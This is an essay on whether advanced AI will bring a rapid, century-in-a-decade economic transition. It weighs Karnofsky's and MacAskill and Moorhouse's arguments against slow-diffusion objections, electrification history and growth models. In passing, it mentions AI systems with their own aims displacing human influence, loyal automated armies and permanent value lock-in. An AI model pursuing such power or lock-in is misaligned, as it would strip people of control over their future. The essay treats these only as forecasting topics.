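# Slow diffusion and modest productivity estimates as objections to a rapid AI transition

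## The claim that AI will compress a century of change, and the objection to it

AI may come to do the work of scientists and engineers. Some writers infer that the coming decades will bring far more technological change than any earlier period of the same length, and that what people do in those decades will matter for a very long time. The pivotal-century thesis is the claim that AI developed this century will shape humanity's long-run future to an unusual degree. A narrower claim, often made alongside it, is that AI will cause a compressed transition, in which decades or a century of technological change take place within about ten years. Since 2023, some economists and computer scientists have replied that economies and institutions change slowly, even when the technology available to them improves fast.

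### The pivotal-century thesis

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the thesis in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He saw a good chance that technologies built this century would end the period in which humans in their present form have the most influence over world events, and that whatever took over that role (perhaps digital people, or AI systems with their own aims) would create civilisations stable enough to fill the galaxy for billions of years. People alive now would then have the last chance to influence how the change happens. Karnofsky thinks it very unclear whether the result would be good or bad.

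The predicted change would come from AI speeding up research. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes AI he calls PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA could be one system or many that together can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. It doesn't have to match people at every task, but it must be good at research, and it would be especially powerful if that included research into making more and better PASTA.

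On this account, automated research is special because of a feedback loop. For most of history, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. Cold Takes' summary of the series gives a toy example in which eight ideas each raise the food supply by half, so eight units of food become 205, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke about two hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off. Extra resources then made people richer instead of more numerous, and ideas kept arriving at much the same pace. AI systems that do research could close the loop again, because more resources would buy more AI systems. In standard growth models, fully automating idea production (economists' term for the research and invention that raise productivity) sends productivity to infinity this century, which in practice means it rises until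 it meets some physical limit.

Explosive growth means economic growth of at least ten times the past century's annual rate, sustained for a decade or more. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year in living memory, so explosive growth would mean tens of per cent a year. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that the long historical record fits accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously, and he grants that his case would weaken somewhat if better data ruled out that fit.

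In 2021 he also put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives at least even odds that this is the most important century for humans as they are now, because it is their best opportunity to influence what comes after them. He gives at least 25% to the stronger claim that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which requires somebody's values to be locked in permanently. Treating his two thirds as the chance of PASTA gives overall probabilities of roughly one in three for the first claim and one in six for the second. He admits the numbers are loose, but with them he claims only a substantial risk that the century is decisive, not a certainty.

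### A century in a decade

The fullest statement of the compressed transition is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025). They ask the reader to imagine every scientific and technological development that would arrive by 2125 at the last century's pace arriving within ten years instead. If the century after 1925 had been compressed in the same way, astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an acceleration on this scale is more likely than not if companies keep scaling AI without a collective agreement to slow down. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, wrote more flatly in its newsletter that a century in a decade is what "we should expect to see".

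Their argument starts from AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to contribute as much. Two trends increase it. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022, and within three years a better model cost about $0.04. The computing hardware available to run models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the number of AI systems developers could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year.

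Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. A 25-fold rise in a year is growth of 2,400%, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort grows 600 times as fast as human research effort. This figure is based on the number of copies, so twice as many AI researchers count as twice the research effort. It leaves out any gain from smarter models, which would make it higher.

This growth does little to advance technology while AI contributes a small share of all research, because a small contribution can grow 25-fold and still be small. The argument therefore starts to apply at parity, when AI systems collectively contribute as much as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one.

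The next step is to turn research effort into technological progress, and here they allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. And researchers working side by side duplicate one another, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. A standard equation from growth economics has a term for each:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

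S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated research, and β, set at 2.4, accounts for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For technology to advance ten times as fast as it does now, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by about another 29 over ten years. The total increase is a little over 600-fold, or about one doubling a year if spread smoothly over the decade.

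| | Growth per year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | about 1.5-fold |
| Research effort needed for a century in a decade | about 100% | 600-fold or more |
| AI research effort after parity, conservative case | 5-fold | about 10 million-fold |
| AI research effort after parity, aggressive case | 25-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, a shortage of electric power has stopped training runs from growing, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the remaining trends have slowed by about 30%. In the aggressive case, training runs still have room to grow and AI systems accelerate AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this feedback loop roughly even odds.

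The gap between the second and third rows of the table is enormous, and it remains even when the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. (The paper later gives the conservative case as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match its table, but the argument holds with the lower figure.) Disputing whether AI research effort grows 25-fold or 5-fold a year therefore does little to weaken the argument. It depends much more on the assumption that AI thinking can replace human research effort broadly enough for these multiples to apply. If research contains steps that more thinking cannot speed up, a ten million-fold supply of thinking may achieve much less than the equation implies.

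The headline claim is also about technology, which can exist for years before many people use it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse go on to predict economic change on a similar scale. They describe an industrial explosion, in which AI and capable robots replace nearly all skilled human labour, so that factories can build more factories without needing more human workers. Output could then double every few years or even every few months. This would require building large numbers of robots that do not yet exist, and they accept that it would start relatively gradually.

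### Three claims that can come apart

Put together, these arguments contain three separate claims:

- AI capabilities rise fast.
- Economic and social change on a matching scale follows within about a decade.
- What happens this century settles how the long-run future goes.

In public debate, people often slide from one of these claims to the next, but each could be true without the one after it. AI could become better than any scientist while hospitals, building sites and courts went on working much as before. The economy could also change beyond recognition within ten years and still leave later generations as free to choose their future as people are today.

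MacAskill and Moorhouse give several separate reasons for the claim about long-run outcomes. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them, but a loyal automated army would not. Regimes decay partly because they have to win over each new generation of supporters, whereas AI systems can keep the same values indefinitely because exact copies can replace them. A first mover might also claim resources, on Earth or beyond it, that nobody could later take back.

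Karnofsky's claim also allows more time, until 2100. The compressed transition has to finish within about ten years of starting, so evidence of a slow decade counts much more against the compression claim than against his.

Measurements from 2026 make it hard to treat this as a dispute about weak models. METR, which tests frontier AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours about half the time, the limit of what METR's present tasks can reliably measure. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall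 of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

### The objection

Most of the objectors can accept those numbers but dispute the claim that economic and social change will follow within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are among the best known. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the transformative effects of AI "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Others are economists who study growth, productivity or employment and often have no settled view about how capable AI will become.

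In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users find things to do with it, such as writing simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt by changing how they work to suit the technology; his example is extreme personalisation. Diffusion usually means the spread of a technology into regular use across firms, households and institutions. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. If he is right, the scores above are evidence about the beginning of the path, and we can learn rather little from them about the rest.

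The objectors' grounds, in brief:

- Firms, households and governments take years to adopt a new technology, as they did with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, meaning those that most of the economy uses and that prompt further inventions.
- Regulators require tests, licences or human sign-off before anyone may sell a medicine or open a power station, and faster invention does not by itself shorten the wait.
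- Much of what people buy involves building, moving or caring for things and bodies, which software cannot do alone.
- AI will take over many of the tasks in a job or an industry and leave some to people, whose pace will then limit the whole.
- Some economists who estimate what AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, expect only modest gains over ten years.

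Several of these grounds rest on the idea of a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the speed of a whole process. If a restaurant buys an oven ten times as fast but keeps its single waiter, the number of dinners per hour soon depends on the waiter, and an even faster oven changes nothing. In growth models, a task like the waiter's, essential and slow to improve, is called a weak link. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and no amount of cooking makes up for having nobody to carry the plates. As cooking gets cheaper, the waiter's wages also take a rising share of each bill. Economists call the same tendency across a whole economy the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and so hold back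 overall growth.

Under full automation, machines would do every task, so no human work would be left to slow progress. The claim of rapid change therefore depends heavily on whether AI can automate all tasks or only nearly all of them. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky himself identifies the chance that AI automates only 99% of research as the weakest point in his series.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident about AI's social effects than the word "normal" might suggest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats these effects as harder to predict than technical capabilities. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay forecasting the next five years, which was strikingly accurate about the technology but much less so about its social impact. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not materialised.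 This uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either a slow or a fast transition.

Both sides agree that institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human deliberation and government timetables to lag far behind technology. They compare this to living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The objectors see this lag as a reason to expect the change itself to be delayed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of it will arrive anyway, and that people will have to make hard-to-reverse decisions about it in a hurry.

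## What earlier technologies suggest about how fast AI will spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, largely because earlier technologies of similar scope did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after many readers had misunderstood them, explains that they expect gradual effects on society even if capabilities keep rising fast. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't test their view, whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough, so most of their argument is about how technologies spread.

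### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan gives each of his four stages (methods, products, early adoption and adaptation) its own measure of progress and sources of delay. Law is a convenient example because he and Kapoor have studied how lawyers might use AI.

Benchmarks measure progress in developing AI methods, such as a language model passing the bar exam. One source of delay at this stage is herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into the same approach.

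The right measure for products is an uplift study, which compares how well people work with and without a tool. Narayanan points out that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. A legal research tool also has to be reliable, and a model that usually finds the right precedent may still occasionally invent one.

Surveys measure early adoption, when individual lawyers try the tool and learn what it is good for. The lawyers learn at human speed, and a new version of the tool can set them back. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that a change in a model's personality is "a whole new switching cost" for its users.

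Adaptation comes last, and economists look for it in economic indicators. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives the example of convincing law firms to adopt an AI tool en masse. Firms might then have to change how they divide up and charge for work, and courts might have to change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think that individual habits change predictably, but that reforms are far more uncertain when many parties have to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernising are plain.

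Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. Narayanan argues that AI developers have finished learning from the internet, so their systems must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed cars on real roads to find out what could go wrong. The argument works well for driving and medicine but less well for mathematics, where developers can check answers without selling a product and where scores have risen very fast since 2025.

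Safety concerns slow adoption further, and much of this delay is deliberate. Prospect magazine describes two of Narayanan and Kapoor's cases. AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis has often failed when hospitals used it, and self-driving cars have kept meeting unusual situations that their makers had not planned for. When a mistake can kill someone, institutions demand proof before they rely on a system, and releasing a newer model doesn't speed up the work of gathering that proof.

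Medicine also shows how safeguards can let people use AI widely while keeping it away from important decisions. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but this includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices with preventing more reckless use. Such safeguards are weaker in much office work, so the safety argument explains slow change in hospitals better than it would in marketing or software.

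### Factories and the electric motor

Narayanan compares adaptation to the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1889 American factories had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.25% of the power driving their machines. Ten years later, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), the share was still below 5%, and only 3% of American homes had electric light. The factory share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

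Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the factory ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. The shafts and belts kept turning all day, even when few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory. At first, owners used electric motors only to replace the engine. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but shafts and belts still carried that power to the looms, and the factory floor was unchanged.

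Engineers next gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft (group drive), and eventually gave each machine its own motor (unit drive). With the overhead shafts gone, machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath them. Owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine considers the resulting gains in output more important than the energy saved.

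To get the full gains from electricity, an owner usually needed a new factory. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace plants that were designed for steam and water power and still worked.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
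|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electric motors came to supply half of all drive power, yet output per hour rose by only 28%. In the next ten years it rose by 72%. David and Wright find that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, with growth accelerating in 13 of 14 industry groups. The gains were much smaller in the wider economy: over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing, about 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% on farms.

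This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well, since the largest gains came only after owners reorganised production. But David and Wright also name other causes. Utilities cut their real prices substantially only after 1914–17, partly because political changes let them escape regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new plant.

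So the delay of forty-odd years between Edison's first sales and the productivity surge depended on the prices, wages and laws of the time, and other general-purpose technologies needn't take as long. Expensive power was part of the reason for the delay. AI looks quite different in this respect, because the price of running a model of any given ability falls quickly.

### Steam, and what slowed it

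Steam power took even longer to spread. Jason Crawford's essay *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) dates the first practical steam engine to 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built one to pump water out of mines. More than fifty years passed before factories used engines widely, and about a hundred before engines drove ships and locomotives. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses.

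Much of the delay came from the engine itself. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a millstone. At first, the best way to run a factory with one was to have it pump water upstream of a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, such as at a coal mine. James Watt's engines turned smoothly and used much less coal, but steam engines remained too heavy for locomotives until engineers learned to use high-pressure steam. Most farms never adopted steam power because the heavy machinery damaged the soil, and tractors became common only with the internal combustion engine.

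The early effects of railways were a misleading guide to their later ones. Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to take them from the station to the farm or house. An American agricultural census of 1860 noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses".

In terms of Narayanan's stages, steam spread slowly mainly because its methods and products improved slowly, whereas factory electrification was delayed more by adaptation. That makes steam the weaker precedent for AI, whose methods are improving very quickly. In October 2024, Crawford listed little memory and little ability to plan among the shortcomings that would make the transition gradual. By 2026, models could often complete METR's long software tasks, which is hard to do without some ability to plan. AI could make progress equivalent to that from Newcomen's steam engine to Watt's in a few years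 and still face delays like those in electrifying factories.

Crawford also observes that each great transition has gone faster than the one before. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that AI will take decades. He finds it plausible that sustained growth will eventually reach 10% or more a year, so his disagreement with people who expect a compressed transition is mostly about timing.

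### Fast access and shallow use

Electricity spread slowly largely because wires had to be built. American farm households got power more than 30 years after cities did, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). AI reaches people through devices and networks they already have, and they can use it by typing or speaking. The report, which comes from a company that sells AI, cites a figure of 40% of US employees using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of one elite college, found 80% adoption within two years of ChatGPT's release and gives similar reasons, because students already owned the devices and the tools were free. But young people at a selective college are among the groups most likely to adopt AI quickly.

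Bick and colleagues, whose 2024 results appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, used nationally representative surveys to compare the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who had used AI, the internet and the personal computer at comparable points after each technology's first mass-market product, which for AI was ChatGPT. By this measure, Americans took up AI faster than either of the others. Adoption varies widely between countries, from above 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to below 10% in many poorer economies.

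AI's spread looks less unusual when measured from an earlier starting point. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts the years from the scientific breakthrough to the first usable product. Electricity took fourteen years, from Edison's Pearl Street power station to the Niagara transmission line of 1896. The personal computer took six, as did AI, from the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In both of the recent cases, a mass standard followed about four years later, with the IBM PC and ChatGPT. Measured this way, AI has spread at work quickly but not without precedent, and firms have adopted it later than their own workers, as they did with electricity and the PC. The result depends a good deal on the choice of milestones, and one could reasonably date AI's first usable product later than GPT-2.

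Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to the uptake figures is that they count anyone who has used AI at all. In his slides, Narayanan compares the 40% of US adults who use generative AI with the 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in which people use it. He estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about a quarter for each hour of use. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the comparison with the PC leaves out hours of use and the high price of a computer. Someone who bought an expensive PC in the early 1980s probably meant to use it a lot, whereas people can try a free chatbot once without planning to use it again.

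They are harsher about a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. More importantly, two months is too short for people to rearrange their work around a new tool, so the chart can't show whether this slow part of diffusion has sped up.

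Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's figures supports their argument less than it seems to. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as evidence that people can have access to a technology without using it. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Having to pick the model themselves seems to have been much of the obstacle for users, and OpenAI removed it with one release. Some shallow use may disappear just as quickly when products improve.

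Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the widespread feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but they now say this was wrong. In the 1990s, people who heard about the internet often waited years for PC prices to fall, and meanwhile got some practice at work or at a friend's house. With AI, new features reach everyone at once, and people must keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", but they don't estimate by how much.

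The uptake figures show that AI, at least in rich countries, has largely avoided the delay electricity faced while wires were being installed, but they can't show whether it will avoid the delay that came from having to build new factories to make good use of electricity.

### Whether AI can shorten the reorganisation

Capable AI systems might spread faster than earlier technologies because they could help reorganise the offices that adopt them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this argument to a 2024 work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Such systems could adapt to the organisation they work in, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own installation. Past delays would then be a poor guide, because people had to do all of the adapting to every earlier technology, such as redesigning factories around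 the electric motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, remains outdated for reasons other than a shortage of clever people. They add that AI is arriving in workplaces that earlier technologies have already made efficient, so it seldom speeds up the parts of a job that slow the rest down. In fields such as law, competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off, and society gains little.

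The strength of these replies depends on what causes the delay. If a firm is slow because its records are disorganized and nobody has written the software to connect them, AI could plausibly fix much of that quickly. But a firm may also be slow because its managers, unions, insurers and regulators can't agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong, and better software doesn't resolve that. Even the technical work still required people in 2025, when OpenAI was sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Nobody has yet measured how much this work shrinks as models improve, so the argument that AI could install itself is plausible but largely untested.

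A related argument is that a system able to do an entire job could take it over much as a new employee would, and the firm might hardly need to change. A tool that does a third of somebody's work, by contrast, forces the firm to reorganise the other two thirds. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start. The 1920s offer some support for this, since the big gains came when owners built new plants instead of adding motors to old ones.

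Narayanan's counterexample is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Employment forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any known ability in which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. The example shows how badly an AI expert can misjudge another profession. It is weaker evidence about systems that could do everything a radiologist does, because no hospital had such a system in 2016.

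The same disagreement comes up over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan told O'Reilly that he didn't expect even this to be an exception to the usual pattern. But in a footnote to the guide, he and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Whether AI belongs in the same class

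Historical cases can supply a typical delay and, where the records are good, its causes. The causes are more useful, because one can check whether each applies to AI, as above. But they can't show that AI is the same kind of thing as a steam engine or a motor. A widely used definition, from the economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw, gives general-purpose technologies four features: much room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies. AI easily meets this definition, but none of the four features concerns whether a technology can do the work of the people who install and improve it, which is what the two sides disagree about. David and Wright also worry that the category has become too loose, since proposed lists range from the waterwheel to the laser. They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate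 revolutions.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend mostly on beliefs about how technological change works, and that technical knowledge of AI does less to settle them than people assume. They think those who call a transformation inevitable carry the heavier burden of argument. That seems right for claims of inevitability, but the case for a compressed transition requires only a substantial probability that one will happen.

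Some critics object to the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and warns that superintelligent AI may bring tremendous changes. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. According to the post, a technology that can do that hardly looks normal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they are describing how AI spreads and how people should treat it, regardless of what it can do. But the more of an organisation's thinking AI takes over, the less it resembles the electric motor, whose benefits depended on people rebuilding factories.

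The choice of precedents also affects the answer. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison but would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. If AI follows the same pattern as information technology, the gain might be modest even after a long wait. These cases are too few and too different for their average delay to mean much.

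Precedent has also been a poor guide to the largest economic changes. The Economist's *The AI boom* acknowledges that a technology able to do almost any task a typical person can do might break with the past, and notes that the sustained growth that came with steam and the faster growth that came with electricity were also unprecedented. Someone in 1700 who forecast the next two centuries from the previous thousand years of technology would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

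## Growth theory: why the tasks left to people can limit output

No earlier technology came close to doing all of an economy's work, so past cases are little help in predicting what would happen if AI did nearly all of it. Economists use models for this instead. Many of the current doubts about explosive growth build on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. (Benjamin Jones teaches at Northwestern University and Charles Jones at Stanford, and each has since written about AI without the other.)

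Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model both production and the search for new ideas as many essential tasks, each done by either people or machines. Bottlenecks may hold growth back while people still do some of these tasks, but growth can explode if AI takes over all of them in both areas.

### Steady automation and steady growth

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, debated with Besiroglu whether advanced AI would cause explosive growth, and explained the 2019 model without equations. Suppose inventing enough to keep the economy growing at 2% a year takes an enormous number of tasks, all of them necessary, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture the result. Machines then take over half the tasks and do them extremely fast. If the people who used to do those tasks stop working, technology advances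 no faster than before, because the other half of the tasks take as long as ever. If they retrain and help with the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers and takes half the time, so technology advances twice as fast.

Clancy then considers gradual automation. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks, increasing the workforce there by 1%. But ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours every year to maintain the same pace of progress. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. He thinks this matches the 20th century, when machines took over much human work but growth in the United States didn't speed up.

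The balance holds only if machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year. People then still do more than a third of the original tasks after a century, and never run out of tasks. If machines instead take over 1% of the original tasks each year, no tasks are left for people after a hundred years. The workforce on each remaining task grows by about 2% a year once half the tasks are left, and by more than 10% a year once a tenth are left. The two paths look almost the same for the first couple of decades. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 2% of their remaining tasks a year since 1950, at a fairly stable rate. This resembles Clancy's steady path, but we can't infer that AI will follow it.

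Clancy sees two ways to get explosive growth. Automation could speed up so much that far more than 1% of the workforce moves to the remaining tasks each year. Or machines could take over every task needed for innovation, which would restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas that Karnofsky describes.

### What unlimited productivity would add

In Clancy's sketch, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti allow some substitution, with an elasticity σ between 0 and 1. They ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks and nothing else changed.

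The easiest case to picture is σ = 0.5, which behaves like a job that people do in steps, one after another. If thinking takes a third of the time and becomes instant, the job takes two thirds as long, and people finish 1.5 times as many jobs. For other values of σ, the model still adds up a term for each group of tasks, and each group's share of the total equals its share of costs. Because σ is below 1, a group's term shrinks as its output grows, so the term measures something like scarcity. Suppose the tasks that machines perfect have a cost share of s. Their term vanishes, and the total falls to 1 − s of what it was. Converting this smaller total back into output gives the formula:

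output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The exponent is 1 when σ = 0.5. It falls to zero as σ falls to zero (Clancy's case) and grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Balsinde repeats the 2% figure in *Past Automation and Future AI* when summarizing a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

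Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3, output then rises by 19%. (Their March 2026 draft prints a multiple of 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19.) The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports the 19% from a journal article by Charles Jones, but describes it as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs. That would give 35%, so the 19% must refer to half of labour.

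These gains are small partly because the derivation in effect assumes that the office workers replaced by machines stay idle. It holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, and that output would rise if any of these workers moved to those tasks. Jones and Tonetti say they are "assuming no other changes", and they present the formula as a warm-up for a fuller model in which workers do move. Both summaries above quote the formula without this caveat.

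If the freed workers and equipment spread evenly over the remaining tasks, and do them as well as those already there, the output of each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Total output rises by the same factor again, which raises the exponent by 1, to 1/(1 − σ). The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. We calculated the rows for moved workers from the model; Jones and Tonetti do not report them.

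| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%), freed workers idle | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Software, freed workers and equipment moved | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Cognitive work (s = 1/3), freed workers idle | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive work, freed workers and equipment moved | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.06 |

At σ = 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive work rises from 19% to 78%. The 78% figure is probably too high, because equipment does much of the remaining work and the displaced office workers bring little useful equipment with them. If they double the workforce on the remaining human tasks while the stock of equipment stays the same, the gain is 48% at σ = 0.3 and 100% at σ = 0.5 (again by arithmetic). Many accountants would also be worse than electricians at wiring houses, at least for some years. The results therefore depend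 a lot on how well people can retrain, which the formula leaves out.

Even the largest figure in the table is less than the sixfold rise that ten years of 20% growth would bring, so in this model, perfectly automating today's cognitive work wouldn't quite produce explosive growth by itself. But cognitive work includes research, and the calculation leaves out how faster research would affect everything else.

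It also leaves out new uses. If software cost nothing and never failed, firms would surely try it on tasks that people do now, and s would rise. Jones and Tonetti's own historical work suggests that most growth comes from new uses. They estimate that if American firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for an additional task, businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023. This estimate is rough, since they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

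AI could have large consequences even if it adds little to GDP. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. For example, someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system can do enormous harm by damaging a single link.

### Why cheap tasks lose their importance

Computers are the standard example of the Baumol effect. When σ is below 1, better machines lower the price of a task proportionally more than they raise the quantity people buy, so the task's share of spending falls. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

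In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Benjamin Jones (2026) makes the same comparison with productivity. Over fifty years, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17, while TFP has roughly tripled. He contrasts computing with restaurants, which work much as they did fifty years ago. Americans spend far more on eating out than on computers, so restaurants' slow progress affects the average more.

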